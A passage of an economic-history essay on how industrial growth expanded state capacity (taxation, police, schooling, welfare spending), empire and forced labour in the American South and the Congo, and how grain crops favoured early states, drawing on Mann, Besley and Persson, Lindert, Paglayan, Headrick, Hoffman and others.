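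Infrastructural power, the reach of a government, has grown over the long run, and very fast since the Industrial Revolution. Despotic power, the ability of rulers to act without consent, shows no such trend. Mann argues that the two differ because the techniques that extend a government's reach, such as writing, coinage and fast transport, are useful to everybody. Temple officials in Mesopotamia developed writing to keep accounts, and it helped kings to rule. Later, traders and priests outside the great empires adopted simpler alphabets and grew strong enough to rival those empires. Growth likewise gives railways and cheap printing to companies, unions and newspapers as well as to ministries. Whether despotic power then grows depends on whether those groups can control the rulers. Mann is more tentative about industrial societies than farming ones, and he says he does not know whether a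 state like the Soviet Union, which absorbed most other organizations, might escape the pattern.

### From factories to tax offices and railways

A government can take little from a family that eats what it grows. Eighteenth-century British governments relied heavily on duties on traded goods, but the threat of smuggling kept those duties low, according to *300 years of UK public finance data* from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster. Industrial workers are easier to tax because their employers pay them in cash and keep records. An official can collect tax on a thousand workers' wages from one factory before the workers receive the money. In the 18 countries covered by Our World in Data's *Taxation*, income taxes began to appear around 1850, and deduction of tax from wages and other payments followed some 25 years later. By 1950 all 18 countries had both. Poor countries today often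 set tax rates similar to those in rich countries but collect much less, because more people can avoid paying.

Governments could also use tools that private companies built. Private companies built Britain's railways, and in 1842 Parliament required them to carry troops and police when the authorities asked. A regiment could travel between Liverpool and Manchester in little more than two hours, instead of marching for two days. A government that feared riots in ten towns, each two days' march from the next, would need a garrison of perhaps 500 men in every town, or 5,000 in all. With a railway, it could keep 1,000 men at a junction and send 500 to each of any two towns on the same day. In April 1848, while the Chartists gathered in London, the government also took over the telegraph to send its own orders and prevent the Chartists from using it.

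Railways and telegraphs also made services cheaper. A British act of 1844 obliged railway companies to run at least one train a day with fares for poor passengers of no more than a penny a mile, and trains that carried soldiers also carried food and letters. A census, which Britain has taken since 1801, can show officials where to build a school or how many men to conscript. Monarchs and elected leaders both used these tools. The French emperor Napoleon III, Prussia's kings and American presidents all used railways and telegraphs to govern at home, and European governments used them to hold colonies.

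### Why a government invests in taxation

Building a tax system costs money now but raises revenue later, when somebody else may be in charge. Besley and Persson, in *The Origins of State Capacity*, ask when a government will do it anyway. In their model, two groups compete for power, and the state can tax only up to a certain rate because people can earn part of their income out of officials' sight. The group in power can raise that limit by hiring inspectors and keeping records, but it must decide before it knows who will govern next or whether the country will face a shared need, such as a war. In a war, whoever governs taxes both groups to fund defence; otherwise, it taxes the other group and keeps the proceeds.

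Suppose the groups are equally rich, and the ruling group values a pound for its own members at 1.5 and a pound for the others at 0.5. An extra pound of tax, half from each group, therefore costs the ruling group 1. In wartime, the pound buys defence worth 2 to the ruling group, a gain of 1. In peacetime, the pound is worth 1.5 to the group if it still governs, a gain of 0.5, and 0.5 if its rivals govern, a loss of 0.5.

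| Chance of war | Chance of staying in power | Expected gain from each extra pound of future tax | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.46 | Invests |
| 10% | 20% | −0.17 | Does not invest |
| 50% | 20% | 0.35 | Invests |

A group that expects to keep power invests in tax collection because it will probably collect the money. A group that expects to lose power invests only if a need shared by both groups, such as a public health service, is likely enough. Growth gives a group that expects to gain from future taxes more reason to invest, since the same tax rate raises more in a richer economy, though the added revenue must still cover the cost of the inspectors. Besley and Persson add that courts and tax offices reinforce each other. Courts that enforce contracts make lending safer, lending enlarges the economy, and a larger economy yields more tax.

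The history of the income tax fits the model fairly well. Britain introduced one in the budget of 1798 to fight France, the United States in 1861 during its civil war, and Sweden in 1861 to pay for its armed forces, although it was at peace. Parliament abolished the British tax in 1816, after Napoleon's defeat and against the government's wishes, and restored it in 1842. But wars do not always lead to higher taxes. Britain fought five major wars between 1701 and 1815, yet the OBR finds that tax receipts stayed at around 8% of GDP throughout the eighteenth century. Governments borrowed instead, and public debt rose from 22% of GDP in 1700 to 155% on the eve of the Napoleonic Wars. Besley and Persson also compared countries, but they describe the results as preliminary correlations.

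### How much states took, and when

The British state's share of the economy changed little during the Industrial Revolution and the rest of the nineteenth century. Public receipts were still 10.1% of GDP in 1900 and 12.6% in 1910, according to the Bank of England series in FRED's *Public Sector Total Receipts in the United Kingdom* (2017). Since the late 1940s they have ranged between 31% and 43%, the House of Commons Library reports. Our World in Data's figures show the same pattern in Britain, France, Sweden and the United States. Taxes took less than 10% of national income in all four until 1910, and the share more than doubled in each between 1920 and 1980.

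A government that takes a constant share of a growing economy can buy more. British output more than quadrupled between 1770 and 1860, so a government that took 8% in both years could have paid for over four times as many soldiers, clerks or policemen if the cost of each had stayed the same. Before 1914 European governments spent their revenue almost entirely on the army, the police, the courts and administration. By 2015, according to the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital and Ideology*, government revenue in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden averaged 47% of national income. Those earlier functions, together with roads and similar works, took about 10% of national income, while pensions took 11%, health 9% and education 6%.

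In *Social spending and the welfare state*, the economic historian Peter Lindert compiles figures for public spending on poor relief, pensions, health, unemployment and housing as a percentage of GDP. The figures exclude education.

| | 1880 | 1910 | 1930 | 1950 | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| France | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 31.0 |
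| Germany | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| Sweden | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 8.7 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 12.8 | 19.4 |

Private charity had not filled the gap earlier, as Lindert finds that it almost never reached 1% of national income anywhere before 1820. If a welfare state is one that spends at least 20% of GDP in these ways, no country had one before the 1960s.

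Growth alone cannot explain this timing, because Britain had been industrializing for more than a century before the share rose much. Two world wars and votes for all adults came in the same few decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. War was not essential, since Sweden fought in neither world war and by 1980 spent more on social programmes than any other country in the table. In *Growing Public*, Lindert attributes the growth in transfers since 1880 largely to democratization, but also gives leading roles to ageing populations, rising incomes, globalization and changes in whom middle-income voters sympathized with. Countries at similar income levels also made different choices. Tax revenue in rich democracies rose from an average of 26% of GDP in 1965 to 35% in 1990, but the sociologist Lane Kenworthy finds that the rise was about twice as large in countries such as Sweden,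 France and Belgium as in the United States, Japan or Australia.

### New voters and new police

The British state acquired a professional police force in the decades when most revenue went on order and war. Many of the gentry had long opposed paid police, fearing that the king would use them against Parliament, as they thought continental monarchs had done. They preferred unpaid magistrates and part-time cavalry. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) argue in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* that the Whigs removed this objection by giving taxpayers control of the money. The Whigs put all civil spending under Parliament in 1831, and the Reform Act of 1832 weakened the hold of the Crown and great lords over elections. The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 gave towns councils elected by ratepayers, which controlled the budget and had to set up a police force.

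In 81 boroughs that had police by 1836, the new forces took an average of 23% of borough spending the following year. Cox and colleagues estimate that the forces raised total borough spending by about 30%.

Cox and colleagues apply the same argument to the Swing riots. They think that voters near the riots backed reform in 1831 because they wanted protection, whereas Aidt and Franck thought those voters backed it as a concession. Landowners had borne the burden of the riots themselves, through burned property, unpaid cavalry service and subscriptions to private associations that prosecuted offenders. Among 119 towns with figures, those that had rioters within 10 kilometres in 1830–31 later spent about 35% more per head on their first police forces than the others. County MPs who had seen more riots were no more likely to talk about disorder in debates on reform, and biographers describe only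 five of the 86 as fearing revolution and supporting reform.

This evidence is only suggestive. The difference in police spending is only marginally significant in the main test, though it is clearer for towns that had many rioters nearby. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that police reform was hardly an issue in the 1831 election, so voters who wanted order were more likely to be rewarding the Whigs for putting down the riots than voting for a police force. London had also had its police since 1829, before any Reform Act, although Parliament checked that force's accounts every year. Still, it is fairly clear that Parliament first gave property owners the vote and a say over budgets, and that they then paid for police who spent much of their time controlling people who had neither.

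Norway, France, Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands followed a similar path. They adopted lasting liberal constitutions between 1814 and 1848, and Cox and colleagues found that each then reorganized its police. The same researchers also cite Mark Dincecco's 2011 research on European public finance, which found that revenue and spending rose sharply once states adopted annual parliamentary budgets. Taxpayers are more willing to pay when their representatives can cut off funds if a ruler misuses them, so a limit on despotic power can increase infrastructural power. The states that adopted such budgets were often building railways and industrializing around the same time, so the increase cannot be credited to parliaments alone. Dictatorships can raise enormous sums too. Mann suggests that Britain mobilized its society more fully in the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union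 did, but by 1943 both dictatorships were spending a larger share of output on the war.

### Schools before votes

In Europe and Latin America, central governments began to fund, run or regulate primary schools an average of 107 years before democracy. A decade before countries became democracies, more than two thirds of children of primary age were already in school. These findings, from Agustina Paglayan's *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), which uses data on 109 countries over two centuries, count against many political scientists' assumption that governments built schools because poor people gained the vote and demanded them.

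Paglayan then compared changes in enrolment between countries that became democracies and those that did not. On average, democratization had little or no effect on primary schooling. It did increase enrolment in the quarter of cases where most children had lacked access to primary school, as one would expect if politicians answer to the majority. Where most children already had access, new democracies expanded secondary schooling instead, even though a sizable minority still had no primary education.

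Paglayan (2022) argues in *Education or Indoctrination* that kings and oligarchs turned to schooling the poor after violence from below had frightened them, hoping that children who learned to obey would not rebel as adults. Frederick II of Prussia, who made schooling compulsory in the countryside in 1763, wanted village children to learn enough not to steal or murder, but worried that if they learned too much they would leave for the cities to become clerks. He had approved similar plans in 1754, after a series of peasant revolts and before the Seven Years' War, to which historians often link the 1763 decree.

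Paglayan followed 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 and found that a civil war raised primary enrolment in the long run by 11.2 percentage points, from about 20% before the war. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan found that this pattern was not explained by efforts to appease the rebels, train industrial workers, prepare for a foreign war or spend new revenue. In the debates of the time, politicians hoped that schools would improve the morals of the poor and prevent another revolt. Leaders of republics had similar hopes. UC San Diego Today's *Education Systems Were First Designed to Suppress Dissent* quotes Paglayan on Thomas Jefferson, who wrote after an armed uprising in Massachusetts that schools should teach citizens to express discontent by voting.

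Early schooling did not closely follow industrialization. Prussia began schooling its children before it had factories, while England, the first industrial country, trailed much of Europe. Governments such as Stalin's began building schools largely to train industrial workers only in the twentieth century. Growth helped pay for teachers and buildings, but rulers' fears often determined when and where schools were built. A school that taught obedience might also teach its pupils to read, and rulers could not control what those pupils read afterwards.

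### When capacity served the many

The benefits of capable states are as well documented as their policing. Lindert (2006) concludes that Europe's welfare states made incomes more equal and lengthened lives without reducing national output, though economists dispute the finding on output more than the one on incomes. Honest elections also need a state that can keep a register of voters, print ballots, guard the boxes and punish bribery. Britain's secret ballot of 1872 depended on local officials doing all of this in every constituency. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let the federal government suspend literacy tests and send its own officials to register voters in the American South. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black adults on the register rose from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967.

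The groups that benefited were usually those that could punish the government for neglecting them. Britain spent relatively generously on its poor until 1834, when a Parliament elected partly by middle-class ratepayers passed a new Poor Law that cut relief sharply. Lindert's *Growing Public* attributes both the earlier generosity and the cuts to the changing interests of people with a political voice. In the American South, Black schools lost teachers after Black citizens lost the vote. Voters can also favour some groups over others. Lindert finds that public pensions in Latin America, southern Europe and eastern Europe favour people from better-paid formal jobs, including civil servants and soldiers.

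Rulers have sometimes provided for people who could not vote them out. The Soviet government provided schools, and Bismarck's provided social insurance. They did this because they feared the workers or needed them, and either reason could disappear. Votes give more lasting protection, but mainly to groups large enough to affect an election. Mann points out that even democratic states have great power over individuals and weak minorities. In 1942 the United States Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of people of Japanese descent on the West Coast. The army used the counts to help remove about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, to camps.

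## Industrial growth, empire and forced labour

Most people under British rule in 1914 lived in Asia and Africa and could not vote for the Parliament that governed them. The economic growth that helped British workers gain the vote also made it cheaper for their government to conquer and hold other countries. This growth made forced labour more profitable in some regions that supplied factories with cotton and rubber.

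### How far Britain pulled ahead

China and India together made 57% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750, but only 8% by 1900. The shares below are Bairoch's estimates, as reproduced in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

| Share of world manufacturing, % | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
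| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Manufacturing in Asia shrank in absolute terms, not just relative to faster-growing countries. Macmillan shows India's manufacturing output per head falling from 7 in 1750 to 2 in 1913, and China's from 8 to 3, on Bairoch's scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Lancashire's mills undersold Asian hand spinners and weavers. The United States and Germany protected their new industries with tariffs, but India's British rulers mostly kept its market open. Colonial rule cannot be the whole explanation, because China declined almost as far under its own government, although treaties that Britain and other powers forced on it after 1842 capped its tariffs. The early figures are rough because nobody counted what villagers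 made at home in 1750.

Britain's lead in total output was much smaller. These shares follow from Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.*

| Share of world output, % | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 19.1 | 27.3 |
| China | 25.0 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
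| India | 24.5 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 4.2 |

Some writers on AI use Britain as a precedent for one country outgrowing the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) reports an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output "during the industrial revolution". A footnote gives the dates as 1500 and 1900, a period that begins more than 260 years before Arkwright's patent. Maddison has no figure for 1760, but his figures for 1700 and 1820 imply that the share probably grew by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 between 1760 and its peak in 1870.

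The eightfold rise is for the United Kingdom without its colonies. Adding India would raise the 1870 share to 21%, more than seven times the British share in 1700, but most of that gain came from conquering an existing economy.

A country's total output was a poor guide to its power relative to other countries. In 1820 China's economy was about six times the size of Britain's, yet Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842.

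### Steamboats, quinine and rifles

Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4% in 1914, according to figures the historian Daniel Headrick cites in *Imperialism and Technology*. The 1914 figure includes former colonies in the Americas, as daviddarling.info's *imperialism in the 19th century* notes. France, Spain and Portugal lost most of their American possessions between 1804 and 1824, McGraw Hill's *Nineteenth-Century Empires* recounts, so Europe's governments lost many colonies before they conquered new ones.

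Headrick noted that historians debated at length why Europeans wanted colonies but took for granted that they could get them. He argues that a few products of industry and science made conquest cheap and fast in places where it had stalled.

Steam power came first, and it mattered because sailing warships could dominate a coast but could not easily fight their way up a river. In 1842 British steamers towed warships up the Yangtze to its crossing with the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government soon agreed to peace.

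Malaria was the main obstacle in tropical Africa. In the early nineteenth century it often killed more than half of the Europeans on expeditions into the interior, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by Headrick. In 1854 the crew of a steamer on the Niger took quinine every day to prevent the disease, and all the Europeans survived.

Guns changed even faster. Until the 1830s, British soldiers used much the same musket as in 1704. Rifled barrels and pointed bullets then made shots accurate over long distances, and breech-loading let a soldier fire several times as fast, even while lying down. The Maxim gun, a machine gun of the 1880s, fired about ten bullets a second. Europeans tried to keep Africans and Asians from getting the newest weapons.

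Telegraphs helped empires control the territory they had conquered. In the 1830s a letter to India by sailing ship usually took five months or more. By the 1870s a telegram took about five hours, so London could move troops from one colony to another before a revolt spread.

All of these tools except quinine were important at Omdurman, near Khartoum, on 2 September 1898. General Kitchener commanded about 25,000 men, most of them Egyptian and Sudanese. Gunboats on the Nile supported them, and a railway his engineers had built across the desert supplied them. They faced the army of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had driven Egypt's forces out of Sudan in the 1880s. Cartwright's *Battle of Omdurman* puts that army at 50,000. Even Egyptian troops with obsolete rifles stopped the Mahdists' charges at 500 yards, well beyond the range of the Mahdists' guns, according to EBSCO's *Battle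 of Omdurman*. About 10,000 Mahdists died, against 47 or 48 on Kitchener's side. The Highlanders' Museum's *The Sudan Campaign* estimates that another 10,000 Mahdists were wounded and 5,000 taken prisoner.

The campaign cost Britain little. Winston Churchill, who fought in it, put the cost of retaking Sudan at about £2.4 million, half of it for the railway. That was about 2% of the British government's annual spending, and Egypt, which Britain had occupied since 1882, paid most of the cost. Indian taxpayers paid for the Indian army, which Britain used as far away as China and East Africa. When the British government borrowed in the 1890s, it paid less than 3% interest a year.

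### Europe's military lead before industry

Europeans had already conquered a third of the world before most of their countries industrialized. In History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that industry therefore cannot explain European dominance. He also rejects disease as the explanation because, although smallpox devastated the peoples of the Americas, people in India had the same immunities as the British who conquered them.

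Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, attributes the early lead to a kind of contest that made European rulers spend heavily on guns, forts and armed ships. In his model, two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as glory or territory. A ruler who chooses to fight pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and a tax system. He then decides how much to spend, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. Each unit he spends costs him c, which includes political costs such as resistance to taxes. If c₂ belongs to the ruler with the higher cost, both fight only when

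P ≥ b × (1 + c₂/c₁)²

and they then spend P/(c₁ + c₂) between them. Weapons improve when total spending is high, because armies and gunmakers learn by doing. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10:

| Cost per unit for each ruler | Prize needed for war | Outcome | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40 | Both fight | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 160 | The weaker ruler stays out | 0 |
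| 5 and 5 | 40 | Both fight | 10 |

Western Europe fits the first row. Its main rulers were fairly evenly matched and could raise taxes without too much political harm. China's emperors fit the second row because they often had no neighbour strong enough to compete with them, and the nomads they did fight were hard to beat with early guns. Rulers in eighteenth-century India fit the third row because they fought constantly but found it hard to raise money. They adopted new weapons quickly, but most of the improvements came from Europe.

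Hoffman also argues that Europe's kings fought so often because they enjoyed the glory while their subjects bore most of the cost. Major powers spent 40% to 80% of their budgets directly on the military, and between 1550 and 1600 the main European states were at war 71% of the time on average. Between 1500 and 1790, no major monarch lost his throne because of defeat in a foreign war. On this account, the unchecked power of kings over their own subjects helped Europeans gain power over everyone else.

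*Western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* infers from prices in England, France and Germany that Europe's arms makers and armies had rapid, sustained productivity growth well before the industrial revolution.

Hoffman's and Headrick's accounts mostly cover different periods. Headrick attributes the British conquest of India to tactics and organization rather than better weapons, and thinks European expansion was reaching its limits by the early nineteenth century. The British had to retreat from Afghanistan in 1842, and the French suffered heavy losses in Algeria. Europeans could build empires without factories, but their expansion after 1800, from 35% of the world's land to 84%, is much harder to explain without them.

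### Cotton and slavery in the American South

When factory demand for a crop rises, the workers who grow it may be paid more, or their employers may try harder to stop them leaving. Suppose a worker picks cotton worth $100 a year. Planters competing for free workers might pay $70, while food, clothing and guards for an enslaved worker might cost $40, so slavery saves the planter $30 a year per worker. If the cotton doubles in value, the free wage might double to $140 while an enslaved worker still costs $40, and slavery then saves $100. Rising demand therefore gives slaveholders more reason to prevent escape, even as it gives free workers more bargaining power. British employers had a weaker version of the same motive when they prosecuted workers for leaving during booms.

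In 1790 American planters held about 700,000 people in slavery and grew very little cotton. Separating the seeds from the fibre of most varieties by hand took too long until Eli Whitney patented a simple machine, the cotton gin, in 1794. By 1860 about four million people were enslaved, and the South produced about four million bales a year and supplied roughly three quarters of the cotton that British mills used. Congress had banned the import of captives from 1808, so slaveholders in Virginia and Maryland sold people to the new cotton states or took them there. About a million people were forced to make this journey between 1790 and 1860, and the sales often separated parents from children.

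The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode estimate from plantation records that the amount of cotton a person picked in a day also rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attribute the increase mainly to new seed varieties whose cotton was easier to pick. The historian Edward Baptist attributes it to whipping, which overseers used to enforce rising quotas. Olmstead and Rhode do not deny the whipping, but point out that planters had always whipped people, so it cannot easily explain such a steady increase.

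Cotton wealth also gave planters political power. The Constitution counted three fifths of enslaved people when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slave states about twenty extra seats after the 1850 census. After an 1831 slave revolt in Virginia, several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.

Ending slavery in the South took a civil war. By about 1880 the region was growing more cotton than in 1860. The workers were legally free, though many were poor sharecroppers in debt to their landlords. The mills' demand for cotton had made slavery more profitable, but cotton could be grown without slavery.

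### Rubber in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled at home under a constitution and with an elected parliament. In the Congo, which belonged to him personally rather than to Belgium, he answered to no parliament. Other governments recognized his claim in 1884 and 1885. The air-filled tyre, which John Dunlop patented in 1888, created a huge market for rubber, first for bicycles and then for cars. Wild rubber vines grew across the Congo's forests.

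Villagers in the Congo Free State could feed themselves, so few had any reason to spend weeks in the forest collecting rubber for what the companies offered. This would have given them bargaining power in a free market, but Leopold's government claimed the rubber as its own and set each village a quota. Soldiers held women hostage until the men delivered it, and flogged or shot people in villages that fell short. Some cut the hands off the dead to show their officers they had not wasted bullets. Officials earned bonuses on the rubber they collected. Exports rose from about 100 tonnes a year around 1890 to about 6,000 tonnes in 1901. Estimates of deaths from violence, hunger and disease range from about one million to ten million, because nobody took a census until the 1920s.

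E. D. Morel, a clerk for a Liverpool shipping firm, worked out from the cargoes that the Congo's rubber was produced by forced labour. Ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly officers, guns and ammunition, with hardly any goods to pay for the rubber. He and others campaigned in Britain and the United States, and in 1908 Belgium's parliament took the colony away from King Leopold II. Cheaper rubber from plantations in Asia soon replaced most of the wild rubber. Many of the plantation workers were migrants from India and China, bound by contracts that made it a crime to leave.

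### How much did slavery add to British growth?

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had paid for Britain's industrial revolution. Critics replied that the profits were too small. By conventional estimates the slave trade itself earned about 0.5% of British national income, though the economic historian Barbara Solow put the profits from owning slaves at about 5%.

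Heblich, Redding and Voth's *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (2023) compared places within Britain. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it compensated the owners, and the records of their claims show where they lived. Rich places might have both bought more slaves and built more factories, so the study used differences in slave wealth that came from the weather at sea rather than from local conditions. When bad weather slowed a voyage, drinking water ran out, disease spread and more captives died, so the traders lost money and were more likely to leave the business. Places whose ancestral slave traders had lost fewer captives had more slave wealth in 1833, more cotton mills, higher property values and a smaller share of workers in farming.

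Heblich and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole country using a model in which owners invested part of their slave wealth near home. They concluded that national income in 1833 was 3.5% higher than it would have been without slavery, equal to about a decade of growth in income per head at the time. Capitalists gained 11% and workers 3%, while landowners lost a little under 1%. In the places most involved in slavery, incomes rose by more than 40%.

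The local comparison is stronger evidence than the national figure, which depends on the model. A gain of 3.5% is large for one source of wealth, but British output more than doubled between 1770 and 1830, so on this estimate slavery explains only a small part of the industrial revolution. The study measures the wealth that Britons drew from slavery, but not the benefit of the cheap cotton that enslaved Americans picked for British mills long after 1833. Within Britain, most of the gain went to the capitalists who were already beginning to challenge the landed elite.

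### What limited the concentration

Britain could not stop its industrial techniques from spreading abroad. Its share of world manufacturing peaked around 1880, and by 1900 the United States had overtaken it. Germany's share rose from 4.9% to 13.2% between 1860 and 1900. Broadberry finds that the United States and Germany overtook Britain in income per head more by moving workers out of farming, which Britain had done earlier, than by copying its factories.

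Japan's share of world manufacturing was still small in 1900, but its new army and navy defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Like the European powers before it, Japan then took colonies, in Taiwan and Korea. The spread of industry dispersed power among the industrial states long before the people they ruled gained a share of it.

Modern weapons spread faster than industry. In 1896, two years before Omdurman, an Ethiopian army destroyed an Italian force at Adwa. Ethiopia had almost no industry, but its emperor, Menelik II, had bought modern rifles and cannon from Europeans, including the Italians. From 1899 the Boers, white farmers in southern Africa armed with German rifles, held out against Britain for two and a half years. Britain needed nearly 450,000 troops and more than £200 million to defeat them, over eighty times the cost of the Sudan campaign. Many of the later conquests also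 earned little. Some colonies acquired after 1870 barely covered their running costs, according to daviddarling.info, though particular investors and officials could still profit from them.

Two world wars between the industrial powers left the European empires short of money and soldiers. About 2.5 million Indians served in the Second World War, and by its end Britain owed India more than £1 billion. Nationalist parties had organized mass support, and both the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the old empires. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, and seventeen African countries followed in 1960 alone. Membership of the United Nations grew from 51 countries in 1945 to 127 in 1970, mostly because of decolonization.

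By then superior technology was no longer enough to win, and Headrick concludes that power over people is "often ephemeral." France controlled the air over Indochina and Algeria but had to leave both, because insurgents could fight in forests, mountains and cities where aircraft were of limited use.

Independence did not close the economic gap between rich and poor countries. The richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950, according to Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden's *GDP per capita since 1820* (2014). In *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*, Maddison expected Asia's share of world income to return almost to its 1820 level by 2030, after fast growth in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and then in China and India. Decolonization therefore dispersed political control decades before world output became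 less concentrated, but in many new states power passed to a local army or a single party.

### Did empire slow reform at home?

The economist J. A. Hobson argued in 1902 that empire enriched a few financiers and distracted voters from reform. Others have suggested that empire made reform easier, because discontented workers could emigrate and self-governing colonies showed that extending the vote was safe.

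There is little evidence of either effect for Britain's Second Reform Act. Middleton, in *The Second Reform Act and the Politics of Empire*, searched parliamentary debates, newspapers, periodicals and pamphlets from 1852 to 1867 and found that people seldom connected the empire with reform. Their foreign examples of democracy were usually America or France. Only one speech in Parliament seriously compared the government's ban on meetings in Hyde Park with its methods in Jamaica, where the governor had killed hundreds of people while suppressing a rebellion in 1865. Freda Harcourt proposed that Disraeli used a military expedition to Abyssinia to unite the country after the unrest over reform, but admitted that much of her argument was speculative. Middleton allows that assumptions about empire might have influenced people who never mentioned it.

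People cited Australia's secret ballot more often than any other colonial example. Supporters pointed out that it worked in a British community, while critics complained that it had lowered the tone of politics, and one alleged that a member in Victoria had taken his seat in shirtsleeves. The politician Henry Fawcett used a related argument to support a wider franchise, saying that Britain was encouraging labourers to emigrate to places where they would have the full rights of citizens.

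The connection was closer in 1832, when the reform debates covered both the campaign against slavery and the cost of the colonies. In that case, reform at home affected the empire. The Reform Act abolished many of the small boroughs where West Indian planters had bought seats, and the next Parliament passed the law to end slavery. That Parliament voted £20 million for the owners, about 40% of a year's government spending, and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

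Countries with and without colonies followed broadly similar paths to wider voting. Switzerland gave all men the vote in 1848 and Norway in 1898, and neither had an overseas empire. Belgium extended the vote to all men in 1893, with extra votes for the propertied and educated, while King Leopold's agents were imposing rubber quotas in the Congo. Empire therefore probably did little to speed or delay the vote in nineteenth-century Europe.

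Empire had larger effects at home once colonial subjects fought back. General Franco destroyed the Spanish republic after 1936 with a force built around Spain's colonial army in Morocco. In 1958 French officers in Algeria, who feared that Paris would give up the territory, helped bring down the Fourth Republic, and Charles de Gaulle replaced it with a system that gave the president much more power. In Portugal, junior officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974. Within two years the Portuguese had elected a parliament, and almost all of their remaining colonies were independent.

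## Revenue that rulers can take without bargaining: grain and oil

King Leopold collected the Congo's rubber without asking any parliament, and the income never made him answerable to the people who gathered it. Rulers had revenue of this kind long before factories. Hanson estimates that the earlier shift from hunting to farming made world output grow more than a hundred times as fast, though still too slowly for anyone to notice. Over the following millennia, many farming regions acquired chiefs, and some acquired kings, armies and tax collectors.

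### Why grain is easier to seize than cassava

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that the rise of states depended more on how easily somebody could take the crop than on whether farmers produced a surplus. The usual explanation, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that the surplus fed rulers and soldiers. Wheat, barley and rice ripen all at once, so a family has to store enough to last until the next harvest. Grain also keeps well and contains a lot of energy for its weight, so a tax collector who arrives after the harvest can find the food and carry it to a distant capital. Cassava, a starchy root, is harder to tax, and the political scientist James Scott observed that "History records no cassava states". It can stay in the ground until the family wants to eat it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, which makes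 them heavy to move.

On this view, a ruler can tax farmers who have no surplus, because the tax creates one by reducing the population. Suppose that 100 farmers in a valley grow 100 units of grain and each needs one unit to live. A ruler takes a fifth of the harvest, families go hungry, and the population falls. Each remaining farmer has more land, and when 64 are left they grow 80 units, or 1.25 each. The ruler takes 16 units, which feed 16 officials and soldiers, and each farmer keeps one unit, as before.

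Farmers may avoid crops that a ruler can take. If he takes a quarter of the grain but cannot take root crops, a farmer does better with grain only where it yields over a third more than roots. States should therefore appear where grain greatly outperforms the alternatives, not necessarily wherever land is fertile. Bandits can steal stored grain too. In Mayshar and colleagues' model, farmers are better off under a selfish ruler who keeps bandits away than with bandits and no ruler.

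To test the theory, they used descriptions of 1,248 preindustrial societies, most from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They ranked political organization on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that lived mainly on cereals stood 0.7 of a level higher than others. But a state might force its subjects to grow grain, so, as Aidt and Franck did with the distance from Sevenoaks, they used an instrument, the difference between the calories that the local climate would allow from the best cereal and from the best root. With it, they found that growing cereals raised a society by more than one level, the step from a large chiefdom to a state. Fertile land had no effect once they allowed for cereals, and societies that lived on roots had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm.

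Grain-growing regions may differ from others in unmeasured ways, such as disease. Mayshar and colleagues therefore also studied what happened after 1492, when ships began to carry maize and potatoes to the Old World and wheat to the Americas. Political hierarchy grew where the new crops increased grain's advantage over roots, but not where they merely made the land more productive. The evidence about taxation covers only 56 societies. Mayshar and colleagues accept that none of their tests is conclusive, and that grain might have encouraged states in other ways, for example if villages needed leaders to run shared granaries.

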